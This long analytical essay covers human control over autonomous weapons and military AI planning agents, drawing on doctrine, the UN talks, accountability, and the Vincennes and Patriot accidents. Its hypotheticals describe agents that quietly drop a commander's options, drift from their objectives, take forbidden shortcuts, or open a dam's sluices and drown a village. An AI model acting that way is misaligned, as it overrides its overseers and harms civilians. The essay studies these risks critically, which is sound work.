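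Human staffs also leave out options, such as when they bring a general three plans and omit a fourth. But they know her preferences, and she can visit them while they plan and ask what they are doing. An autonomous agent could make a thousand choices about what to leave out before anyone checked its work.

This shows only that late approval is not enough, but Annett and Giordano claim it shows more. At nine o'clock the commander can no longer choose freely, but she can still refuse, and refusing would save the people in the boat. Annett and Giordano's remedy should add to the veto rather than replace it.

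They rule out approval at every step, because it would throw away the machine's speed. Instead they would build the commander's preferences into the software from the start, as constraints and weights that apply to every decision. They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, and describe it with a model borrowed from signal processing. A machine's behaviour, *A*(*f*), has slow and fast parts, where the frequency *f* is how often something changes. Intent, policy and long-term aims are slow, while reactions to local events are fast. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), turns each part up or down, much as an equaliser does with bass and treble. On the simplest reading, the governed behaviour is

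*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

If the pull of new targets has a strength of 0.8 and the commander sets its weight at 0.25, its strength falls to 0.2. She might want the weight to fall further near a village. Annett and Giordano are also working on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that authority could shift between person and machine by degrees.

Taken literally, the model is flawed because frequency measures how often something changes, while a commander cares more about how much harm it does. Opening a dam's sluices happens once, but it can drown a village. In signal processing, a single sharp event contains every frequency in equal strength, so turning down the fast ones would leave a weaker event that lasts longer. That makes sense for a drumbeat, but not for opening a dam. Objective drift is usually gradual, so SYNTHComm, which preserves slow components to keep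 the mission steady, might preserve the drift too. Annett and Giordano also use *S*(*f*) for both the resulting behaviour and, in the caption to their diagram, the supervisor's constraints.

They may intend the spectrum mainly as an illustration. If so, only a set of constraints and weights remains, like those of the drone on the mill road, and the commander still has to supply numbers she may not know.

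### What a test of SYNTHComm would measure

Annett and Giordano report no trial, but several of their claims are open to one.

The claim about late approval is the easiest to test. Researchers could have officers fight the same simulated battle twice, once with an agent that plans freely and submits its plan for approval at the end, and once with an agent whose preferences the officers set beforehand, with the same power to veto its plan. They would count how many workable options remained at approval and how many planted mistakes the officers caught. If setting preferences beforehand neither left officers more options nor helped them catch more mistakes, it would have failed as a remedy.

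Testers could also change one weight at a time. If they halve the weight on chasing new targets, the agent should chase fewer, and its other behaviour should change only in ways they predicted. To test the constraints, they could feed the agent false reports that make breaking one look attractive. They should repeat both tests after a week of operation, once the agent's memory has filled up.

Annett and Giordano make the broader promise that control will persist as a property of the system even when nobody intervenes. They need to say what would count as a loss of control before anyone can test this. They describe a "measurable control surface" but give no unit for it.

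### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Annett and Giordano read it as requiring human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force, but object that it gives no doctrine for providing it.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though many people assume it does. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2018 the American government told the UN talks that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people may exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends the drone to the ferry landing with careful bounds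 could therefore satisfy the directive without watching it fire, which is closer to meaningful human command than to meaningful human control.

Before a weapon reaches a commander, the directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions to the approval requirement include operator-supervised guns that defend a ship against sudden missile attack.

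This directive is the source of the familiar definition of an autonomous weapon system, which depends on what the weapon can do without an operator. Sari (2026) notes that an operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so another machine can't fill the role. Autonomous weapon systems include weapons that a person can watch and override, but not those that only attack targets an operator has selected, which the directive calls semi-autonomous. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate".

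The current version dates from 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, still cited it for the department's term in October 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. That suggests no revision had replaced it by then, but pressure for change is growing from the president and the Senate. In June, the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons.

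People on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons use the same words for different machines. According to Horowitz and Kahn, someone who hears "autonomous weapon" may picture a cruise missile that can fly without GPS, or a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. They say such a difference partly caused this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon prefers "autonomous weapon systems", a much broader term. Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors only updating the definitions.

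Horowitz and Kahn also separate three stages: deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it, and using a particular weapon on a particular target. Software that recommends targets works at the middle stage, so they don't count it as a weapon. This is reasonable as a definition, and the directive takes the same approach. But the planning agent that removed the brigade commander's options also worked at the middle stage, so the definition doesn't cover it.

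### The wording before the United Nations

On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on such rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 voting members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The 70 are a majority of the members, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

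On 4 September a group of government experts adopted a report that negotiators can build on. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the group of targets themselves. But if they name only a class of targets, such as radars, and the system decides which ones to attack, it still counts as autonomous under this definition.

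The text may also reach further than the American definition. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted version requires only that the parts operate together. In a network where one drone finds a target, a program checks it and a distant gun fires, the parts may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the text could cover any part capable of contributing, perhaps even a planning agent, and armies might have to put all of them through legal review. The chair said the new wording meant much the same as the old. Sari doubts this and says it is unclear whether governments intended the wider reach.

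The phrase "meaningful human control" has dropped out of the talks. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' working draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft of July 2026 required human judgement and control and listed measures for achieving them. One was oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep. Other paragraphs would have banned weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, and required the machines to be predictable, traceable and explainable. The predictability requirement is hard to reconcile with meaningful human command as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, because they think it may be impossible to predict what a machine will do in every circumstance.

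The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out a bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but go back to carrying civilians before the weapon arrives. Because this approach narrows what the machine may attack, it depends less on anyone's ability to intervene.

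Governments weakened the text in the final week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those responsible, but still counts the result as affirming that the law requires human control and judgement. At the closing session, Türkiye's delegate called the requirement "control and human judgment". If the report uses that word order, a lawyer could argue that only the judgement has to be human.

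Türkiye also put on record its interpretation that the text creates no new legal standard, doesn't require constant direct control, and allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On this reading, a commander who sets those parameters complies with the text even if she can't reach the weapon later in the mission. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Governments can therefore accept the same wording and still control their weapons in very different ways.

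### Answering for a subordinate that cannot answer

The negotiators seem to agree that responsibility can't pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes that principle in the draft, but argues that responsibility means little unless people have meaningful control over the weapon. Defenders of meaningful human command have to show that it is fair to hold a commander responsible for acts she couldn't stop.

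A commander often answers for what a human subordinate does, as the brigade commander does for the company at the river. This is fair partly because the captain leading the company answers for it too. She can refuse an unlawful order, she has to explain herself afterwards, and a court can send her to prison. The brigade commander is relying on someone with her own reasons to behave well. A machine has no such reasons, and punishing it would achieve nothing. If a machine replaces the captain, nobody bears her share of the responsibility unless the brigade commander takes it on.

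Neither a shell nor an autonomous system can be held responsible for what it hits. A gunner is clearly responsible for a shell she fires, and she knows roughly where it will land. An autonomous system with discretion chooses its target after she launches it, so she is responsible for a choice she didn't make.

Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), models meaningful human control on the legal doctrine of command responsibility. Under this doctrine, superiors are guilty if they had effective control over subordinates who committed war crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Applied to machines, the doctrine would require a commander to find out how her machines behave and to stop them when they behave badly, but not to watch every act. If the log shows that a drone attacked an ambulance, and she launches it again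 unchanged, she would be responsible if it attacked another.

Command responsibility suits mission command well, but it doesn't transfer completely to autonomous systems. A commander can't punish a drone, though she can ground it and report the fault. The bigger problem is that the doctrine makes her answer for someone else's crime, and most war crimes require a guilty mind, which the law doesn't attribute to machines. If a drone hits an ambulance, there may be no crime for her to answer for. Lawyers would have to extend the doctrine or use it only as a standard of care.

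It is also unclear what she should have known. Tests may show that a system takes forbidden shortcuts in one task out of a hundred. That is more than she knows about most of her captains, but she still can't tell which task it will be. Commanders already use artillery with a known rate of misses, and they can do so lawfully because they know roughly where the misses fall and can weigh the likely harm. They can't do the same for shortcuts that nobody has imagined.

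Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, places responsibility on the decision to field and employ the weapon. A commander trains her captains for years, but an autonomous weapon arrives already developed, and she can't retrain it during an operation. The officials who certified it did the work that instructors do for a captain, and they had time, test results and lawyers to consult before they signed their approval. The commander is then responsible for where she uses the weapon, for example if she sends a drone built for open sea into a crowded street.

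Hepworth and colleagues reason similarly that people always decide to deploy the machine, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They would hold the whole military unit accountable. But it's possible that nobody in the chain made a bad decision, and a court can't imprison a unit. Hepworth and colleagues also warn that soldiers may start to treat machines as characters. In their example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, which the soldiers could easily mistake for affection. Soldiers who believe a vehicle can be loyal may also find it natural to blame it when something goes wrong.

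The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a gap in responsibility would remain. He thought it unfair to blame the programmer for choices the machine made later, or the commander for choices she couldn't control, and senseless to blame the machine. He would be right in a case like that of the planning agent that floods the valley to keep the enemy on the east bank.

| Person | Decision | Would be at fault for |
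|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Wrote a test that counts only enemy vehicles | Leaving out dangers a competent engineer would include |
| Certifying official | Approved the agent for use with a dam | Skipping trials that included the sluices |
| Brigade commander | Gave the agent the sluices | Ignoring signs that it might open them |
| Operator | Watched the agent's plans | Having time to stop it and failing to |

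In most real floods, at least one of these four people would probably have been careless, and an investigator using Miller's and Corn's approaches would identify them. If all four did their jobs well and the agent still opened the sluices, nobody is to blame for the villagers' deaths.

People also cause disasters for which no one is to blame. Ramos's platoon shot fellow Rangers, relying on three sources that agreed, and it would be hard to call that a crime. The responsibility gap that machines add is narrower, consisting of acts that would be crimes if a person had done them. A captain who knowingly drowned a village to stop a ferry would go to prison, but when an agent does the same thing for the same reason, there may be no one to hold criminally responsible.

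Part of the responsibility gap can be closed without finding anyone guilty. States already answer under international law for violations by their armed forces, and they could compensate the villagers whoever was at fault. An army can also remove a commander from her post for what happened under her command, as navies do with captains whose ships run aground while they are asleep. Imprisoning her without fault is much harder to defend, and even dismissal is fair only if she had some choice. The essay in The Forge argued that subordinates shouldn't answer for tasks they had no right to question. Likewise, a commander who must answer for an autonomous system that headquarters sends her needs the right to refuse to use it.

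## How control and acceptance change in the first years of automation

A commander may have the right to refuse a machine and still find, a year after accepting it, that she has little say in what it does. Armies seldom decide all at once how much discretion to hand over. They begin with a machine that only advises and gradually reduce their control over it, sometimes without changing the rules.

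### From advice to intent

The armed drone at the ferry landing could pass through six stages in a few years.

| Stage | What the drone does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Marks boats that look military | Decides, and fires another weapon herself |
| Approval of each attack | Proposes an attack and waits | Studies the picture, then agrees or refuses |
| Routine approval | Proposes an attack and waits | Glances at the picture and agrees |
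| Veto | Attacks after 30 seconds unless she stops it | Watches |
| Supervision of many | The same, along with 19 other drones | Looks at whichever drone sends an alert |
| Intent | Chooses its attacks within its bounds | Sets purpose and bounds, reads the reports |

Formally, the commander is in the loop as long as the drone waits for her approval, and on the loop once she can only veto its attacks. By the end she is out of the loop for most attacks, which is roughly what Hepworth and colleagues mean by meaningful human command.

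Approval becomes routine without anyone ordering it. Suppose the drone is wrong about one boat in 200 and the operator handles 40 requests a shift. She sees a mistake about once every five shifts, and the rest of the time her checking only confirms the drone's reports. Her superiors can measure how long she takes, but not which mistakes more careful checking would catch. Within a month or two she will probably only glance at each request, though the army can still truthfully say that a human approves every attack.

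Each stage also makes the next easier to justify. If an operator takes two seconds to decide and nearly always approves, an officer can reasonably point out that giving her a veto instead would produce the same results sooner. If she hardly ever uses the veto, she seems to have time for more drones. With 20 drones she can't follow any of them closely, and it starts to look more honest to have her write good orders beforehand than to rely on her veto.

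### What pushes armies along and what holds them back

Jamming is probably the strongest pressure towards autonomy, because it gives armies a reason to skip the middle stages. Gerald Mako describes drones that fly without a constant live link as fairly common in Ukraine (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The need for speed has the same effect in missile defence. A shortage of trained operators encourages armies to have one person supervise many machines, which is the aim of the Pentagon's $100 million orchestrator prize.

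An enemy's use of autonomous weapons, or even a rumour of it, can also change what a state accepts. Mako expects the first state that makes autonomous killing normal to change what every other state thinks it can safely forbid. He also worries about "bottom-up normalization", in which commanders at the front come to see taking people out of the loop as a practical necessity and don't wait for permission. Software makes this easier, because armies wrote their rules for equipment that stays the same for years after they buy it. Within a week, an update can change a drone from one that needs a person's approval to strike to one that strikes unless a person vetoes it, and there is no purchase to review.

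Accidents slow delegation, and so does the law, which in most readings calls for some human judgement over the use of force. Distrust among soldiers can also slow it. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reported on a survey in which frontline personnel were apprehensive about robots, even though the robots were supposed to spare them dull, dirty and dangerous jobs. The survey was done before most soldiers had used a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of attitudes now.

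The best-documented accidents come from air defence, where armed forces automated early because missiles left them so little time.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

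The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that finds aircraft by radar, gives each one a track number and follows it. Aegis can also fire on its own in its most automatic mode, but that day the captain had to authorise the missiles, so there was a human in the loop with much more control than a veto alone.

Navy investigators later found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew believed they were facing a diving F-14 fighter. One sailor reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment set to listen at the airport, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground. Others called out that the aircraft was descending. The large screens did not show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display during a gun battle.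 A later explanation is that the airliner's track number had changed and its old number now belonged to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed in the old number read the wrong altitude.

Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they were waiting for. The captain of a nearby frigate with older equipment watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

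*A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2025) lists the *Vincennes* among accidents in which people misread an automated system and so trusted it too much. The crew did misread Aegis, but if they had believed its data on the aircraft's altitude, the passengers would probably have lived. The problem was that the screens made the most important fact hard to see.

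The inquiry recommended displays that show altitude more clearly, and the Navy began a long research programme on how crews make decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility.

### The Patriot losses

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air-defence missile system. Its software tracks flying objects, classifies them by speed and path, and ranks the threats. In one mode the crew has to start each engagement, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the crew stops it.

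On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the US Army had defined that class very broadly. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery had no proper link to the wider network, so the crew could not easily check the target with anyone else. They had about a minute to react, believed a missile was heading for them, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react fast and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

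Within two days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot battery killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in his F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the army had crews keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado, so that the system could not fire unless a person acted first. When the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The software was still in automatic mode, and it fired, which the officer had not expected.

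A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared the losses with the number of sorties and engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is roughly one mistake for every 20,000 sorties, but it also means that two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to fire needed the second figure, because if she had heard only the first, she would have had every reason to fire when the system prompted her to.

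The task force wanted operators more involved, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. Training proved the hardest to change. In 2017 John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, was still warning that crews did not get enough of it. He wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to.

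Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare army and navy air-defence incidents with crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus airliners. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and that design, training and procedures can all reduce it. The two military cases need different fixes, though. A clearer display would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a clear display that was wrong. They needed a reason to doubt it and someone to ask.

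### A tendency with many exceptions

The six stages are not a law, because armies do not always go through them in order and sometimes go back. Mines had the human out of the loop from the start, and so does the Harpy once it is in the air. Ships have carried guns with an automatic mode since about 1980, and captains still choose when to switch it on. After 2003 there was pressure for more human involvement in Patriot.

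Some decisions barely shift from people to machines. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The stakes are high enough for governments to resist automation there, even though the need for speed and vulnerable communications seem to favour it more than in any other decision.

The pace of delegation varies with the kind of decision. People have handed some decisions almost entirely to machines with little protest. Few mind, for example, that an autopilot chooses when to bank.

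This tendency is strongest where requests are frequent, mistakes are rare and the link is poor. An army can resist routine approval in particular, because that stage depends on habit. Airports deal with a similar problem by projecting false images of weapons on to the X-ray screens that staff watch. An army could add deliberately wrong proposals to a drone operator's queue and block the weapon from acting on them. If one proposal in 20 were wrong in this way, she would see two every shift, and her superiors could then measure how many she catches. The drawback is that she would spend part of a battle reviewing attacks that aren't real.

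Resisting the pull of a jammer is much harder. No amount of operator training restores a lost link.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance in the task justifies. Its usual form is automation bias, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* stresses that people over-rely even when the evidence contradicts the machine. Under-trust means relying on a system too little, as when an operator overrules a system that performs better than she does. Researchers often call this algorithm aversion. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the task.

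The last few words of that definition matter most. Suppose half the mornings are foggy, and the ferry drone identifies boats correctly 98% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog. The operator, reading the pictures herself, gets 85% right in either weather.

| Operator's habit | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the drone's answer | 98% | 70% | 84% |
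| Always uses her own | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accepts it in clear weather, uses her own in fog | 98% | 85% | 91.5% |

Operators who always trust the drone get almost the same results as those who never trust it. Only operators who know when it performs poorly benefit much from it, and they can't learn this from a single accuracy figure for the whole year.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which he notes some scholars call calibrated trust. The definition works for a survey, but an expectation can be wrong, and he concedes that what users report as trust may be over-reliance. He also describes the opposite error, in which service members are so sceptical that they keep intervening, and the machine the army paid for works no faster than a person.

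### What the surveys and experiments found

In the most useful study for the first years of automation, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how reliance changes with experience. They are the two former Pentagon officials who want clearer definitions of autonomous weapons. They gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries and registered their analysis plan in advance. Some participants had help from a person and others from an AI system, which the researchers described to some as more competent and to others as less competent.

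Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overrate what they know. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was supposed to be.

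An army that issues AI tools to everybody in one year, with a short course, turns many wary people into people who know a little. By this curve, they would be most likely to trust the tools too much soon after they stopped being wary of them. This inference is uncertain because the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned. The participants were also civilians who were not in combat.

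In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the people who would have to accept these systems. In a conjoint experiment, each officer judged hypothetical AI systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko separate the effect of each feature from the rest. Officers trusted a system more if its purpose was not lethal, if it was more precise and if a human kept some control of it. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Oversight also raised their trust, especially international oversight. Rank made only a limited difference.

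Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. It is some evidence, but the officers had time to compare two imaginary systems on a questionnaire. The player in the War College's Pacific game who stood by a flawed plan because the machine had approved it was in a very different position. People can hold sensible views about trust and abandon them under pressure. Lushenko published in January 2026, but the officers answered in 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for less than a year.

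In a related experiment, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons and asked American service members whether they would partner with such weapons on the battlefield. He expects attitudes to carry over between tactics and strategy, and reports that senior British officers in a 2025 study weighed much the same factors as the Americans.

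Nobody has settled whether soldiers would take orders from a machine. Writers on the subject call a human-machine team a centaur if a person directs it and a minotaur if a machine does. Lushenko cites work he published with the philosopher Robert Sparrow for the finding that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. His own result on human control suggests that officers would prefer centaurs. But their preference may make little difference. The planning system that sent the bridging engineers south was already directing people, and the engineers would have received what looked like an ordinary order from division.

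The newest figures, from May 2026, come from researchers at Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public (Defense One, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. They were less than half as likely to go along with a chatbot that was wrong, and more likely to check the tool's confidence indicator.

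Cadets were more positive about AI than the public. Among cadets, 87.7% saw strong benefits in it, against 72.5% of the public, and 79.5% found it exciting, against 61.6%. About twice as many cadets also worried about dangerous consequences. With samples this large, gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points are very unlikely to be due to chance. The same person can evidently be both enthusiastic and sceptical about AI, which is roughly what calibrated trust would require.

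The comparison does not fully support the headline that cadets "can be trained." West Point made AI its academic theme for 2024–25, but it also selects its students carefully, and the study had no group of cadets who had missed the teaching. Horowitz, who commented on the results for Defense One, said that cadets' training is probably not typical of the military today. The sergeants and lieutenants who will approve a drone's requests may be more like the 702.

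### Where things stood in late 2026

According to a report published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian forces had already run a test at the far end of the sequence. Around mid-2024, they reportedly released a swarm of ten drones near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in what the report called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers, with no person involved in the final decision.

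*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states as fact that the test killed at least two people. It quotes the source of the claim, drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal makes clear that Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without people.

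The account is plausible, since each piece of the technology existed in 2024, but its only source is the manufacturer, who has an obvious reason to advertise that his product works. The story embarrasses his own government, though, which makes it a slightly odd advertisement. It is also hard to check, because drones that have cut their link leave little video and few logs. Evidence for the deaths would have to come from another source that observed them.

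Better evidence comes from a July 2026 strike in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis found that the drone had flown with no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near people who were sheltering. The strike documents unsupervised flight with a live warhead, but not a machine choosing to attack people, because the deaths followed from a navigation failure that an old-fashioned missile could also have had.

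Officially, the American systems are at the beginning of the sequence. Agent Network, which MeriTalk dates to 25 June, is meant to give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs it with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, while Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, contribute by building on their existing work. The Department of War promises in its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

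That would make it an adviser. But if it is very fast, officers may routinely approve its options from the first day. If it offers a new option every 30 seconds and an officer needs five minutes to trace where one came from, she can check only one in ten.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) includes doubts from outside the programme. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, had argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing for each token, the fragment of text it handles at a time, and must therefore fail at tasks that need more. An agent can get round this limit by working for longer or by running an ordinary program, which weakens his objection. A defence intelligence official said that offices all over the department are building their own agents and that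 tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Defense One reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible, and an army can't judge how far to trust a system it doesn't know exists.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Annett and Giordano had made much the same argument in May. Such testimony is expert opinion, but Congress could check it if data were published on how long officers spend on each AI recommendation and how often they reject one.

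Two weeks later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robotic systems across the armed forces. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, a four-star officer will lead it, it will have powers like those of a separate service, and the department aims to establish it by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary law. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. New military specialities will let people make a career of operating autonomous systems. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, add that each service will set up its own component. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo with near-term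 deadlines followed exactly two months after the announcement.

How long crews work with a system may matter more than which country they serve. Patriot's history suggests that crews need years to learn where a system fails, and armies usually reassign them before then.

| Event | Documented | Rests on the word of a maker or sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test, about mid-2024 | A drone developer has described it; Kyiv has not confirmed it | Ten drones found and killed soldiers with no human decision |
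| Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026 | Three civilians died; forensic analysis found no operator link | Nothing essential |
| Agent Network, June 2026 | Launch, contractors, participating commands | Commanders stay in charge of every decision |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Announcement, interim team, target date | It will move decisions closer to the front |

### Down to the machine or up to the general

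Hegseth's promise about the front bears on an old disagreement over whether machines will gain local freedom. Kenneth Payne argued that a commander's intent is always incomplete, but he still expected machines to gain that freedom, because communication links are fragile and senior officers have little attention to spare. Simonetti and Tripodi expect the reverse in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control: The End of Auftragstaktik?* (2020).

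Simonetti, an Italian officer, and Tripodi argue that networks give a distant headquarters a live picture of a platoon, and that leaders who crave certainty will use it. Commanders who used to coach their teams start moving them like chess pieces. Automation then speeds up observing, making sense of events and acting, but people still make the decisions. Very fast wars leave no time to pass those decisions through several layers of staff, so they move to the top, where a political leader with an AI "oracle" may see no need for the staff at all. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that such a leader would also find it easier to start a war, because it would seem to carry so little risk.

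They offer two modern examples. In 2003 the entire chain of command watched from afar as the 1st Marine Division advanced into Iraq, while the German 7th Panzer Division had enjoyed real independence in France in 1940. This example is weaker than it looks, because superiors can watch without directing, and they themselves say that the marines kept their autonomy because their superiors chose to leave it to them. Afghanistan is the better example. The authority to approve targets there often moved up several levels to the theatre commander, even when a squad or platoon was to carry out the attack. Radio seems to have had a similar effect on the German divisions that Marco Sigg studied.

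In both wars, though, the enemy could do little to disrupt American communications. The evidence for Payne's view comes from Ukraine, where jamming is heavy and drones now routinely fly without a constant link. A general can't direct forces he can't communicate with. The argument from speed also weakens Simonetti and Tripodi's case, since a president decides no faster than a captain, and neither can decide in microseconds.

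*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites a 1996 article in an American army magazine that predicted mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command". Thirty years later, mission command is official NATO doctrine. But the essay also reports the French army's complaint that centralising digital tools can slow subordinates down or discourage them from acting, so mission command may have survived more in doctrine than in practice. The essay argues that command should shift between central and local control as the situation changes, with large AI systems giving headquarters an overall view and small ones helping front-line units act when they are cut off.

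Both predictions can come true because they concern different decisions. When the link fails, the drone chooses which boat to attack. Decisions about which kinds of boat a drone may ever attack move up to higher headquarters, because every drone of that type shares the same limits and a mistake in them will be reported publicly. Agent Network fits this upward shift, since its partners are regional headquarters. The Autonomous Warfare Command could move decisions up or down, because Hegseth wants money and decisions closer to frontline units but is creating a single four-star headquarters to arrange it.

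The captain at the river would lose discretion, because the drone would choose the means and headquarters would set the limits. She would be left to launch the drone and explain afterwards what it did. Observers should be able to tell fairly early whether this is happening by looking at who has permission to tighten a drone's limits on the morning of an attack, when the captain has just heard that there are families in the barn by the ferry.
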